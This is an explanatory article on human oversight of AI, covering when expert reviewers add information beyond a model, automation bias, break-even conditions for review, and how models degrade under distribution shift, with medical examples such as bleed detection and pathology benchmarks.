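# Human oversight of AI: what expert judgement adds, where models fail in new settings, and how well reviewers catch errors

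## The case for keeping a human expert in the loop

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, police forces and software firms all use some version of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power studied similar arrangements for decades before machine learning reached those settings.

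*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from radiology. An AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency clinician then looks at the flags and the images and decides what to do. If the radiologist thinks the tool is wrong, they change the report. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override, and the person who checks the output, whatever their profession, is called the reviewer. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to treatment that the patient did not need.

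### Three claims

The usual argument for keeping the radiologist there runs together three claims that need separate support:

1. Data leave out context and intuition that experts have.
2. Models therefore fail in settings unlike their training data.
3. A human reviewer will notice the failure and correct it.

One reason to keep an expert in the loop is side information, meaning what the expert knows about a case that is not among the model's inputs. For example, a radiologist who has read in the notes that a patient had brain surgery last week expects some blood on the head scan, while a tool that receives only the image cannot allow for it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe a simple version of this arrangement, in which the model produces a score and the reviewer decides whether it makes sense given everything else they know.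 The head scan is less simple because the radiologist also re-reads the image, which adds a second reading but no extra information.

A model that fails in a new setting has generalised poorly, meaning that it performs badly on cases that were not in its training data. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is used on. This happens, for instance, when a tool trained on adults' scans at one hospital is used on children's scans at another. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) warns that systems can drift when they are used on new patient populations, when clinical practice changes, or even within the same population over time. Engineers try to contain the problem by stating an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work and has been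 shown to work. If a driving system's domain is motorways in dry weather, a snowy mountain road lies outside it.

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release will always leave gaps and people have to supervise the agent while it runs.

Missing context is less closely linked to failure than it seems. A tool can perform poorly at a new hospital because the scanner is a different make, which has little to do with anyone's intuition. It can also lack much of the context and still do well in a new place, if the missing facts rarely change the answer.

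### Why noticing does not follow

Experts may not catch a model's failures in new settings even if they know things the model does not, because that knowledge may be unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose a new scanner produces images on which an AI tool misses small bleeds. The radiologist knows that the patient had surgery last week, but nothing in the patient's notes points to a problem caused by the scanner. To catch the error, the radiologist has to find the bleed unaided, on a scan that the tool has just marked as clear.

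Even a reviewer with the right knowledge needs several other things. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can actually change the outcome. A stop button that does not work fails this test.
- **Epistemic access:** they know that a risk is present and what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** they can keep their attention on the task and act on what they decide.
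- **Fitting intentions:** they want to avert the risk.

Side information meets part of the second condition and none of the others. Gaube and colleagues split noticing into three steps. The telling sign has to reach the reviewer in time, and the reviewer has to spot it and interpret it correctly. Organisations can also cause oversight to fail. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

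Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A radiologist who has watched the tool get a hundred scans right may glance at the next one, see no highlighted region and sign it off. Laboratory experiments have measured the effect many times. The World Economic Forum's article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) supports experienced judgement but concedes that automation bias affects experts as readily as novices. If that is right, the expertise behind the first claim offers no protection against one of the main threats to the third.

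Catching errors is also only half of the reviewer's effect. Take some invented numbers. A tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, but also overrides 40 of the 950 correct readings. The hospital ends up with 60 wrong reports where the tool alone would have left 50, even though the reviewer found most of the mistakes. Let *e* be the share of outputs the tool gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review lowers the number of errors only if

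*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 60%, *f* has to stay below about 3.2%. If the tool improves until it errs on 1% of scans, the same reviewer can afford to spoil only about 0.6% of the correct readings. So a better tool leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes of their own. (The formula counts all errors alike. A hospital that fears missed bleeds more than false alarms would weight them differently, and might reasonably accept the 60.)

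### In, on and over the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the system's output takes effect only after they have reviewed or approved it, like a radiologist who must confirm each reading. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, like a supervisor of a fleet of driverless cars. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, like a hospital safety officer who reads an AI tool's monthly error figures.

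Choosing a form of oversight means trading control against speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. On-the-loop control preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a driverless fleet, a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind will wander. Over-the-loop control can handle any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The 2026 paper recommends combining the three according to the stakes, and keeping case-by-case approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people.

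### Who relies on the argument

Regulators support keeping a human in the loop, most visibly in the EU's AI Act, which uses human oversight to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The EU's data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions.

Safety engineers have long relied on human reviewers. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, write that partial automation has so far assumed human oversight as "a central risk mitigation measure". They work in AI assurance, which means gathering evidence and using it to justify confidence in a specific claim about a system in a specific use. For example, a hospital might test the bleed detector on its own past scans to support the claim that the tool is safe for its adult emergency patients.

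The World Medical Association asks for more human oversight of AI than any other professional body. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. The association also wants physicians to keep practising essential tasks so that they can still do them without AI.

Builders of software agents rely on people too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. This suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to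 how much human review a system will need.

In business, this case is usually called verification. In May 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that responsible AI efforts fail unless organisations cultivate the human expertise to verify what AI produces. According to Career Ahead's *Beyond Verification*, 84% agreed. Fahn and Gong (2026) conclude in *The Verification Shift* that firms should move their best people from producing work to checking it, and stop treating checking as a junior task. The panel's vote shows that the argument is popular among people who advise on AI, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes.

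The panel was less comfortable with oversight in 2025, when 77% of its 30 members rejected the idea that effective oversight reduces the need for systems to explain their outputs, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*. Several warned that reviewers who cannot see why a system reached its answer end up simply approving it. The article also recommends training reviewers in how AI systems fail, because knowing the subject is not enough.

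### Who disputes it

Green, the best-known critic, reviewed 41 policy documents and came to question whether people can supervise AI as such policies require. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, who are then asked to supervise them. They also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and call the overall record mixed.

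Relins and Birks make a more radical objection. They accept human review for narrow tools that output a score, but call it "conceptually incoherent" for many of the jobs that police forces want to give general-purpose AI, such as summarising evidence. To find an error in a summary, the reviewer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the system redundant, or work it out, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save.

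This argument goes a bit too far, because checking work is often faster than producing it. An officer, for example, can compare each sentence of a summary with the witness statement faster than they could write the summary. But Relins and Birks are right about omissions. If the summary leaves out an alibi, only someone who has read the whole statement will know, and reading it uses up most of the time saved.

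Other critics think review could work but usually isn't set up properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do the job. It recommends testing directly whether reviewers have these. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that reviewers stay competent through practice, and that AI is now taking over the work that provides it.

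Öykü Işık, quoted in Career Ahead, objects that checking every output by hand loses the speed and volume that make AI valuable. The common compromise is to send people only the unusual or high-stakes cases. This works if the unusual cases can be identified, but a model outside its operating domain may not be able to identify them.

### Two standards of success

Saying that oversight "works" can mean that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, or only that they do no worse than the person alone. Suppose that out of 100 bleeds, a radiologist alone misses 10, the tool alone misses 6, and the two together miss 8. The hospital was right to buy the tool, since patients are better off than before, but on missed bleeds the radiologist's review makes the tool's results worse. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI needs to compare the two together with the unaided person, while the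 decision to keep the reviewer depends on the comparison with the AI alone.

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they also do better than the AI alone. Synergy is the most demanding of the three goals Gaube and colleagues set for oversight. The other two are taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors.

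In theory the pair should never lose to either member. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, rates a detector by its sensitivity, *d′*, which is zero for pure guessing and rises as the detector separates bleeds from healthy scans more cleanly. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) considers an ideal person who knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its alerts accordingly. The combined sensitivity is then at least as high as the better of the two, and at most

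√(*d′*² of the person + *d′*² of the machine)

If a radiologist scores 1.5 and a tool scores 2.0, the ideal pair would score between 2.0 and 2.5. If a real pair scores below 2.0, the radiologist is giving the tool's advice too little weight, since following it every time would have scored 2.0.

As AI improves, it gets harder for human review to produce better results than the AI alone. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The *oversight paradox* article puts the strongest GPT-4 baseline at 39% in late 2023 and the leading model of 2026 at roughly 94%. A reviewer who is much weaker than the system can still improve its results, but only by knowing which few answers to change.

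Neither standard covers accountability. An institution may want a named physician to answer for a diagnosis even if the physician never makes a diagnosis more accurate. That is a coherent reason to keep a person in the loop, although Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the claims

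Mathematical theory can only partly answer whether experts know something useful that a model lacks. It can identify the conditions under which extra information would improve a decision, but not whether a given radiologist meets them. Records of real decisions provide more direct evidence because they include cases in which experts overrode a model. These records are hard to interpret, however, because they usually don't show what would have happened if the other option had been chosen.

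The cleanest evidence of how models fail in new settings comes from benchmarks, where researchers train a model in some environments and test it in others. However, the researchers choose how those environments differ, and the changes a hospital faces may not be similar. External validation tests a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. This measures how much performance drops at a real site, but often leaves the cause unclear.

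In laboratory experiments, researchers plant errors in a system's output and count how many the reviewers catch. This isolates cause and effect, but the setting is artificial. Comparative trials measure the expert, the AI and the two together, and a study needs all three measurements to apply both standards of success. Most trials are too short to reveal fading skill or attention, so evidence of those has to come from long-term observation and accident reports. An accident report can explain a single failure in great detail, but it doesn't show how many failures reviewers prevented. Assurance documents show what an organisation has committed to checking about its reviewers, and their reliability depends on the evidence that supports them.

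## Theory: when an expert knows something the model cannot learn

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether a prisoner would reoffend. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one screens them. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

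The clinicians lost even though, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians. They also report a later count by Grove and colleagues, who found 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas won 63, clinicians won 8, and 65 showed no difference.

Experts' inconsistency explains much of this. In 1970, Goldberg took 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test and fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula contained nothing the clinician didn't know, but it gave the same answer to the same case every time.

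Meehl allowed one important exception. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would set the equation aside, because the broken leg settles the case and such injuries are too rare for the equation to include.

The broken-leg example works because the fact is certain and its effect is nearly certain. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. A parole officer who finds a prisoner evasive in an interview may have learned something, but it is weaker evidence than a broken leg. An expert who overrides a good formula on every hunch will make less accurate predictions than the formula alone.

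### Less accurate, but still informative

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, gave the idea of side information a testable form. Call the outcome *Y*, the recorded inputs *X* and the expert's side information *U*. Then

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *U*) + noise

The expert's forecast, *Ŷ*, also depends on *X* and *U*, plus the expert's own noise, while an algorithm can use only *X*. As an example of such noise, one cited study found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

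An expert can forecast much worse than the algorithm and still have something to add. Suppose a recorded factor moves the outcome up or down by 10 points and an unrecorded one moves it up or down by 1, so the true outcome is 11, 9, −9 or −11. The algorithm predicts 10 or −10 and is always off by 1. The expert knows the direction of both factors but not their size, and counts each as 1 point. The expert's forecasts are therefore 2, 0, 0 and −2, which are always off by 9.

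Anyone who has both forecasts can still work out the exact outcome. If the algorithm predicts 10 and the expert predicts 2, the unrecorded factor must be positive and the outcome is 11. If the expert instead predicts 0, the outcome is 9. So a contest of the kind Meehl reviewed cannot show whether the expert is needed.

A better approach is to look at cases with the same recorded inputs and check whether the expert's forecast still says anything about the outcome. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't. In symbols, *Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that the outcome and the forecast are independent once *X* is known. Alur and colleagues test this with a procedure they call ExpertTest:

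1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Measure the loss of the expert's real forecasts, for example by counting the wrong ones.
3. Flip a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts, so that each case gets the one made for its twin. Then measure the loss again.
4. Repeat the coin flips many times, and see how often the swapped forecasts do as well as the real ones.

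If the expert used only the recorded inputs, swapping the twins' forecasts will make them more accurate about as often as less accurate. If swapping nearly always makes the forecasts worse, the expert must have used information outside the record to tell the twins apart. The test is less reliable when the twins don't match exactly, because the expert may have reacted to a small difference in the recorded inputs.

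### The bleeding study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, a risk score based on nine inputs, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and then had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

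| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Based on these figures, a manager might well use the score instead of the doctors' judgement. With a cut-off of 1, more low-risk patients would be sent home than under the doctors' decisions, and hardly any more higher-risk patients would be missed.

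ExpertTest, however, found evidence that the doctors used information beyond the score's nine inputs. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44, which would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand tries. No algorithm restricted to those nine inputs could have told the patients in a pair apart. One plausible explanation is that the doctors knew which patients were taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score leaves out this medication, and the patient's record may too, but a doctor can ask the patient about it.

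This is strong evidence that the doctors had side information, but not that they had a lot of it. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions would have changed nothing, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. Admission itself may also have affected the outcomes, since a patient in a hospital bed can get an urgent procedure more easily than one at home. The researchers argue that this matters less here because a different specialist decided on the procedures, and because they counted readmissions.

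### Patients who look the same to a model

An invented example shows how much such information can help. One hundred patients have identical records, and 10 of them need admission. Any model must give all of them the same risk, 10%. A doctor examines them and marks 20 as worrying, including 8 of the 10. The risk is now 40% among the marked patients (8 of 20) and 2.5% among the rest (2 of 80).

Admitting the patients the doctor marked is still less accurate than sending everybody home. It produces 14 wrong decisions (12 needless admissions and 2 missed patients), compared with 10. But all 10 are missed patients, so most hospitals would rather admit the marked patients.

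Real records are rarely identical. In Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with matching inputs, most of them only a handful of people. The researchers therefore used a looser idea, algorithmic indistinguishability. A group of patients *S* is indistinguishable to a class of models if, for every model *f* in the class,

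|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

where *α* is a small number. In words, once a patient is known to be in the group, no model in the class can say much more about that patient's outcome. If the doctor's decisions still track outcomes inside the group, the doctor is adding something those models lack.

When the class of models was small decision trees, the patients fell into just seven groups, and the doctors' decisions remained informative within them. But on 724 patients held back for testing, adding the doctors' decisions only cut the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance.

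The doctors' knowledge was more useful in some groups of patients than in others. One policy consulted them in a single group and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with the 77% of patients in this second group whom the doctors had admitted. Guidelines recommend catching at least 99% of patients who need admission, so no hospital should adopt the policy as it stands. But the result suggests that a hospital could get most of the benefit of its doctors' judgement by consulting them on a small share of cases.

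Experts can also add information when they see only what the model sees. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Everyone worked from the image alone. On 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight models reported a collapse. In that group, one radiologist cleared 43% of the patients without a collapse, but also cleared 16% of those with one. The paper concludes that radiologists outperform every model on this group. The models are easy to beat there, because a model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero on the paper's measure. Still, the radiologists had detected something in the images that all eight models missed.

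### Knowing more without deciding differently

Extra information is useless if it leaves the decision unchanged. In the example of the 100 patients, if missing a patient is 50 times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit all 100, because even a 2.5% risk is too high to send someone home. If missing a patient is no worse than a needless admission, it should send all 100 home, because even the marked patients are more likely than not to be fine. The doctor's marks affect the best decision only if a miss is between 1.5 and 39 times as bad as a needless admission.

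Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make this objection to the work of Alur and colleagues. They define boundary regret as the loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing from the expert, which is zero when that choice is still the best one. They prove that the value of consulting an expert equals the average boundary regret over everything the expert might say, and a proof-checking program has verified the result.

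A test of the idea used chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions, making 25 combinations. When misses and false alarms were treated as equally bad, the X-rays within each combination on which the radiologist's reading most improved the prediction also tended to be those on which it was most valuable to the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations, even though the radiologists knew just as much as before.

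This matters for deciding which cases to send for review. When both kinds of error were weighted equally and there was time to review 10% of the X-rays, choosing cases by boundary regret raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to add the most information raised it by 4.6, barely more than the 3.9 from choosing at random. These figures may overstate how much the radiologists helped, because the researchers took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. But the comparison between selection methods seems fair, and it is evidence against the common practice of sending experts whatever they know most about.

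### When intuition deserves trust

Some of what experts bring is intuition they cannot put into words. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein spent his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

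Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any reliable public cue would already be in the price.

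Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early twentieth-century physician seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

Few oversight jobs clearly meet both conditions:

- **Weather forecasters** who correct a model's temperature forecast find out the next day whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein note that they do worse with hail.
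- **Radiologists** work with fairly reliable cues, but learn from their overrides only if the hospital tells them what the surgeon or the next scan found.
- **Emergency doctors** may never hear about a patient they sent home who went to a different hospital.
- **Judges** who override a risk score to keep someone in jail cannot find out whether that person would have reoffended.
- **Supervisors of driverless cars** may see too few failures to get any practice at spotting them.

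Kahneman and Klein also found that experts' skill varies between tasks within their field. Auditors, for example, can be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Experts' confidence doesn't indicate which tasks they do well, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

Experts may not notice when a model fails in a new setting, because intuition depends on recognition and the setting may be new to them too. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. Klein would reply that real experts can tell when a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman worries more about professionals who carry their confidence over from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. The argument for the expert is strongest when the setting is new only to the model, as when a hospital uses a tool trained on adults to read children's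 scans and the radiologist has been reading such scans for twenty years.

### Does side information shrink as models read more?

The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine inputs, but a current model can take in the whole patient record, the scans and a transcript of the consultation. If the patient mentions blood thinners, the model's input includes that fact, so the expert's advantage should shrink.

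This objection is right, within limits. Side information is whatever the model lacks, so the bleeding study cannot show that doctors would add anything to a model with far more inputs. A hospital with such a model would have to run the test again. Researchers often skip this test. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) calls experts' richer context a "widely accepted assumption", and its experiment deliberately gave the human participants extra information.

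Much of what a medical record contains is there because a clinician noticed something. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give the example of an order for a lactate test, which gives a model evidence that somebody already suspects the patient is deteriorating. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed almost as well as models that used the full record.

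They also cite tests of an early version of a widely used sepsis model. Counting all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model scored 0.62, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss. Without the predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment, it scored 0.47. A newer version's score hardly dropped in a similar test (from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90), so not every model depends this heavily on clinicians. When a model does, removing clinicians from the bedside would also remove some of its best inputs.

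That is a good argument for keeping people who examine patients, but a weaker one for keeping reviewers who have only the same record as the model, because they have no side information. They can still help by reading the record better than the model does, as the radiologists did with some of the X-rays, but that advantage will probably shrink as models improve.

### The break-even rule

Whatever the reviewer knows, it affects the number of errors only through the share of the AI's errors they correct, *d* (called *c* in the opening section), and the share of correct outputs they spoil, *f*. With an AI error rate of *e*, the opening section's condition for review to reduce errors can be rearranged as

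*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / *d*

Take 1,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs:

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 30 | about 36 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28 | about 58 |
| 7% | 70 | 42 | 28 | about 70 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 |

This reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate is just under 7%. At lower error rates, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, and with a very accurate AI the total number of errors more than triples.

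The same rule applies to the X-ray study. All eight models reported a collapsed lung in each of the 148 disputed patients, so they were wrong about the healthy ones. The radiologist described above caught 43% of those errors but wrongly rejected 16% of the correct readings. Following that radiologist would reduce errors only if more than about 27% of the group were healthy. For the other two radiologists, the thresholds are about 26% and 37%.

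*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold for review that takes costs into account. Review is worthwhile if the AI's error rate exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For example, if a review costs £2, an error costs £100 and 3% of reviewed items are still wrong, review is worthwhile when the AI's error rate is above 5%.

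AI reviewers can follow this kind of rule, at least roughly. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial drafts written by AI. The researchers told it the error rate and the costs. At those costs, checking every line was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. The model nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to that threshold.

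All of this assumes that *d* and *f* stay fixed when the AI's error rate changes, and they probably don't. Laboratory experiments suggest that people catch fewer errors as they come to trust a system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that *d* also falls when the outputs need more reviewing time than the staff have, because some go unchecked or all get a quicker look. It cites evidence that patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

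A more trusting reviewer also overrides the model less often, which lowers *f*. If *d* fell to 20% and *f* to 1%, the break-even point would drop from 7% to just under 5%. So a reviewer who catches half as many errors can still be the better choice.

Review works better when it focuses on difficult cases. Suppose that of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 are among 200 difficult cases and 10 are among the other 800. Reviewing everything leaves about 58 errors, as before, while reviewing only the difficult cases leaves about 39. But someone has to know which cases are difficult, and in a new setting that knowledge may be out of date. If the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 20% when it moves to another hospital, the same reviewer checking every case goes from adding errors overall to removing more than a quarter of them. The hospital won't know whether such review adds or removes errors until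 it measures the AI's error rate there.

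## Benchmark tests: models in environments they were not trained on

A hospital about to buy a bleed detector usually has an error rate from the developer's own tests. Developers train the model on part of their data and count its errors on the rest. If the tool misreads 40 of 1,000 held-back scans, its true error rate is probably between 3% and 5%.

That estimate assumes that future scans come from the same distribution as the test scans, meaning the same mix of patients, scanners and labelling habits. Testing on another 10,000 scans from the same hospital would narrow the range, but it would not show how well the model performs at another hospital.

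### A ceiling on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what anyone can guarantee about a model trained in one setting, *S*, and used in another, *T*. For any model *h* in a given class of models,

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + *λ*

The error in the new setting is at most the sum of three things:

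- ***ε*ₛ(*h*)** is the model's error in the old setting.
- ***d*(*S*, *T*)** is a distance between the two settings. Take any two models from the class and count how often they disagree with each other in each setting. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces.
- ***λ*** is the error of the best single model for both settings, adding together its error rate in each.

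Suppose a tool errs on 4% of scans at its old hospital. The pair of models whose disagreement rate changes most between the hospitals disagrees on 5% of scans at the old one and 30% at the new one, so half the distance is 25 points. The best single model errs on 1% of the old scans and 2% of the new ones, so *λ* is their sum, 3%. Adding the three terms, the tool's error at the new hospital is at most 32%, though it could still be 4%.

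The last term covers cases in which the data look the same but the right answers differ. If one hospital counts traces of old blood as a bleed and another doesn't, their scans may be indistinguishable, and no model could then give the right answers for both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a distance of zero may not be enough for this reason. Engineers often try to make two settings look alike to a model, but this can raise *λ*. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that one such method left *λ* much higher than it was for an ordinary pretrained network.

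The bound rarely gives a usable number. Calculating *λ* takes correct answers from the new setting, and anyone who has those can simply measure the tool's error there. The distance needs no correct answers, but estimating it from a sample adds a margin of

4 √((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*)

where *m* is the number of scans from each hospital, *v* measures how flexible the class of models is, and *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With *v* at 1,000, which is tiny by modern standards, 100,000 scans from each hospital and *δ* at 5%, the margin alone is about 198 percentage points. Getting it down to 10 points would take roughly 60 million scans from each.

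The distance is also pessimistic, because it can be large even when a model works well in both settings. Researchers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two settings apart, with higher accuracy indicating a greater distance. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested Virchow2, a large model trained on tissue images. The model's internal features predicted which hospital an image came from with 95.7% accuracy, which suggests a distance near the maximum. The same features predicted the type of tissue with 98.8% accuracy.

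### Slides from an unseen hospital

Instead of relying on a guarantee, researchers can hold out a whole environment from training and measure how well a model performs in it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets for this purpose, each divided by hospital, camera, country or a similar feature.

The Camelyon17 dataset contains about 456,000 small square images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The model must predict whether the centre of each image shows breast cancer. Half of them do, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers trained models on images from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose between versions, and tested the chosen versions on the fifth. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth.

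To check whether the score was lower only because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the slides were readable, and a single local example recovered about half of the loss.

Other WILDS datasets showed drops too. The measures differ from row to row, but higher is always better:

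| Task | New in the test | Score in familiar settings | Score in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Name animals in wildlife photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat in field photos | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Complete a programmer's code | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. On Camelyon17 all three did worse than ordinary training, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

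These drops don't show how often models fail in new settings, because the researchers chose datasets that had large drops. They left out several that didn't, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. They also chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most unusual. The same models averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used that hospital to select the models.

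Models can do worse on some groups for reasons other than distribution shift, as one of the rejected datasets shows. It covered street stops by New York police, and the task was to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others, but training a model specifically on those groups or locations didn't help, so distribution shift was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the records for those groups and locations were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

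### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues, examined the problem across several fields of deep learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises this research as showing that networks tend to learn the easier feature when more than one leads to the right answer.

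Each hospital has its own staining procedure, which leaves a signature on every slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models trained on tissue images and found that all of them had strongly picked up this signature. When the models got the type of cancer wrong, they tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same hospital. If most of a hospital's examples are lung tumours with a purple tint, for instance, a model may mistake a purple-tinted breast tumour from that hospital for a lung tumour.

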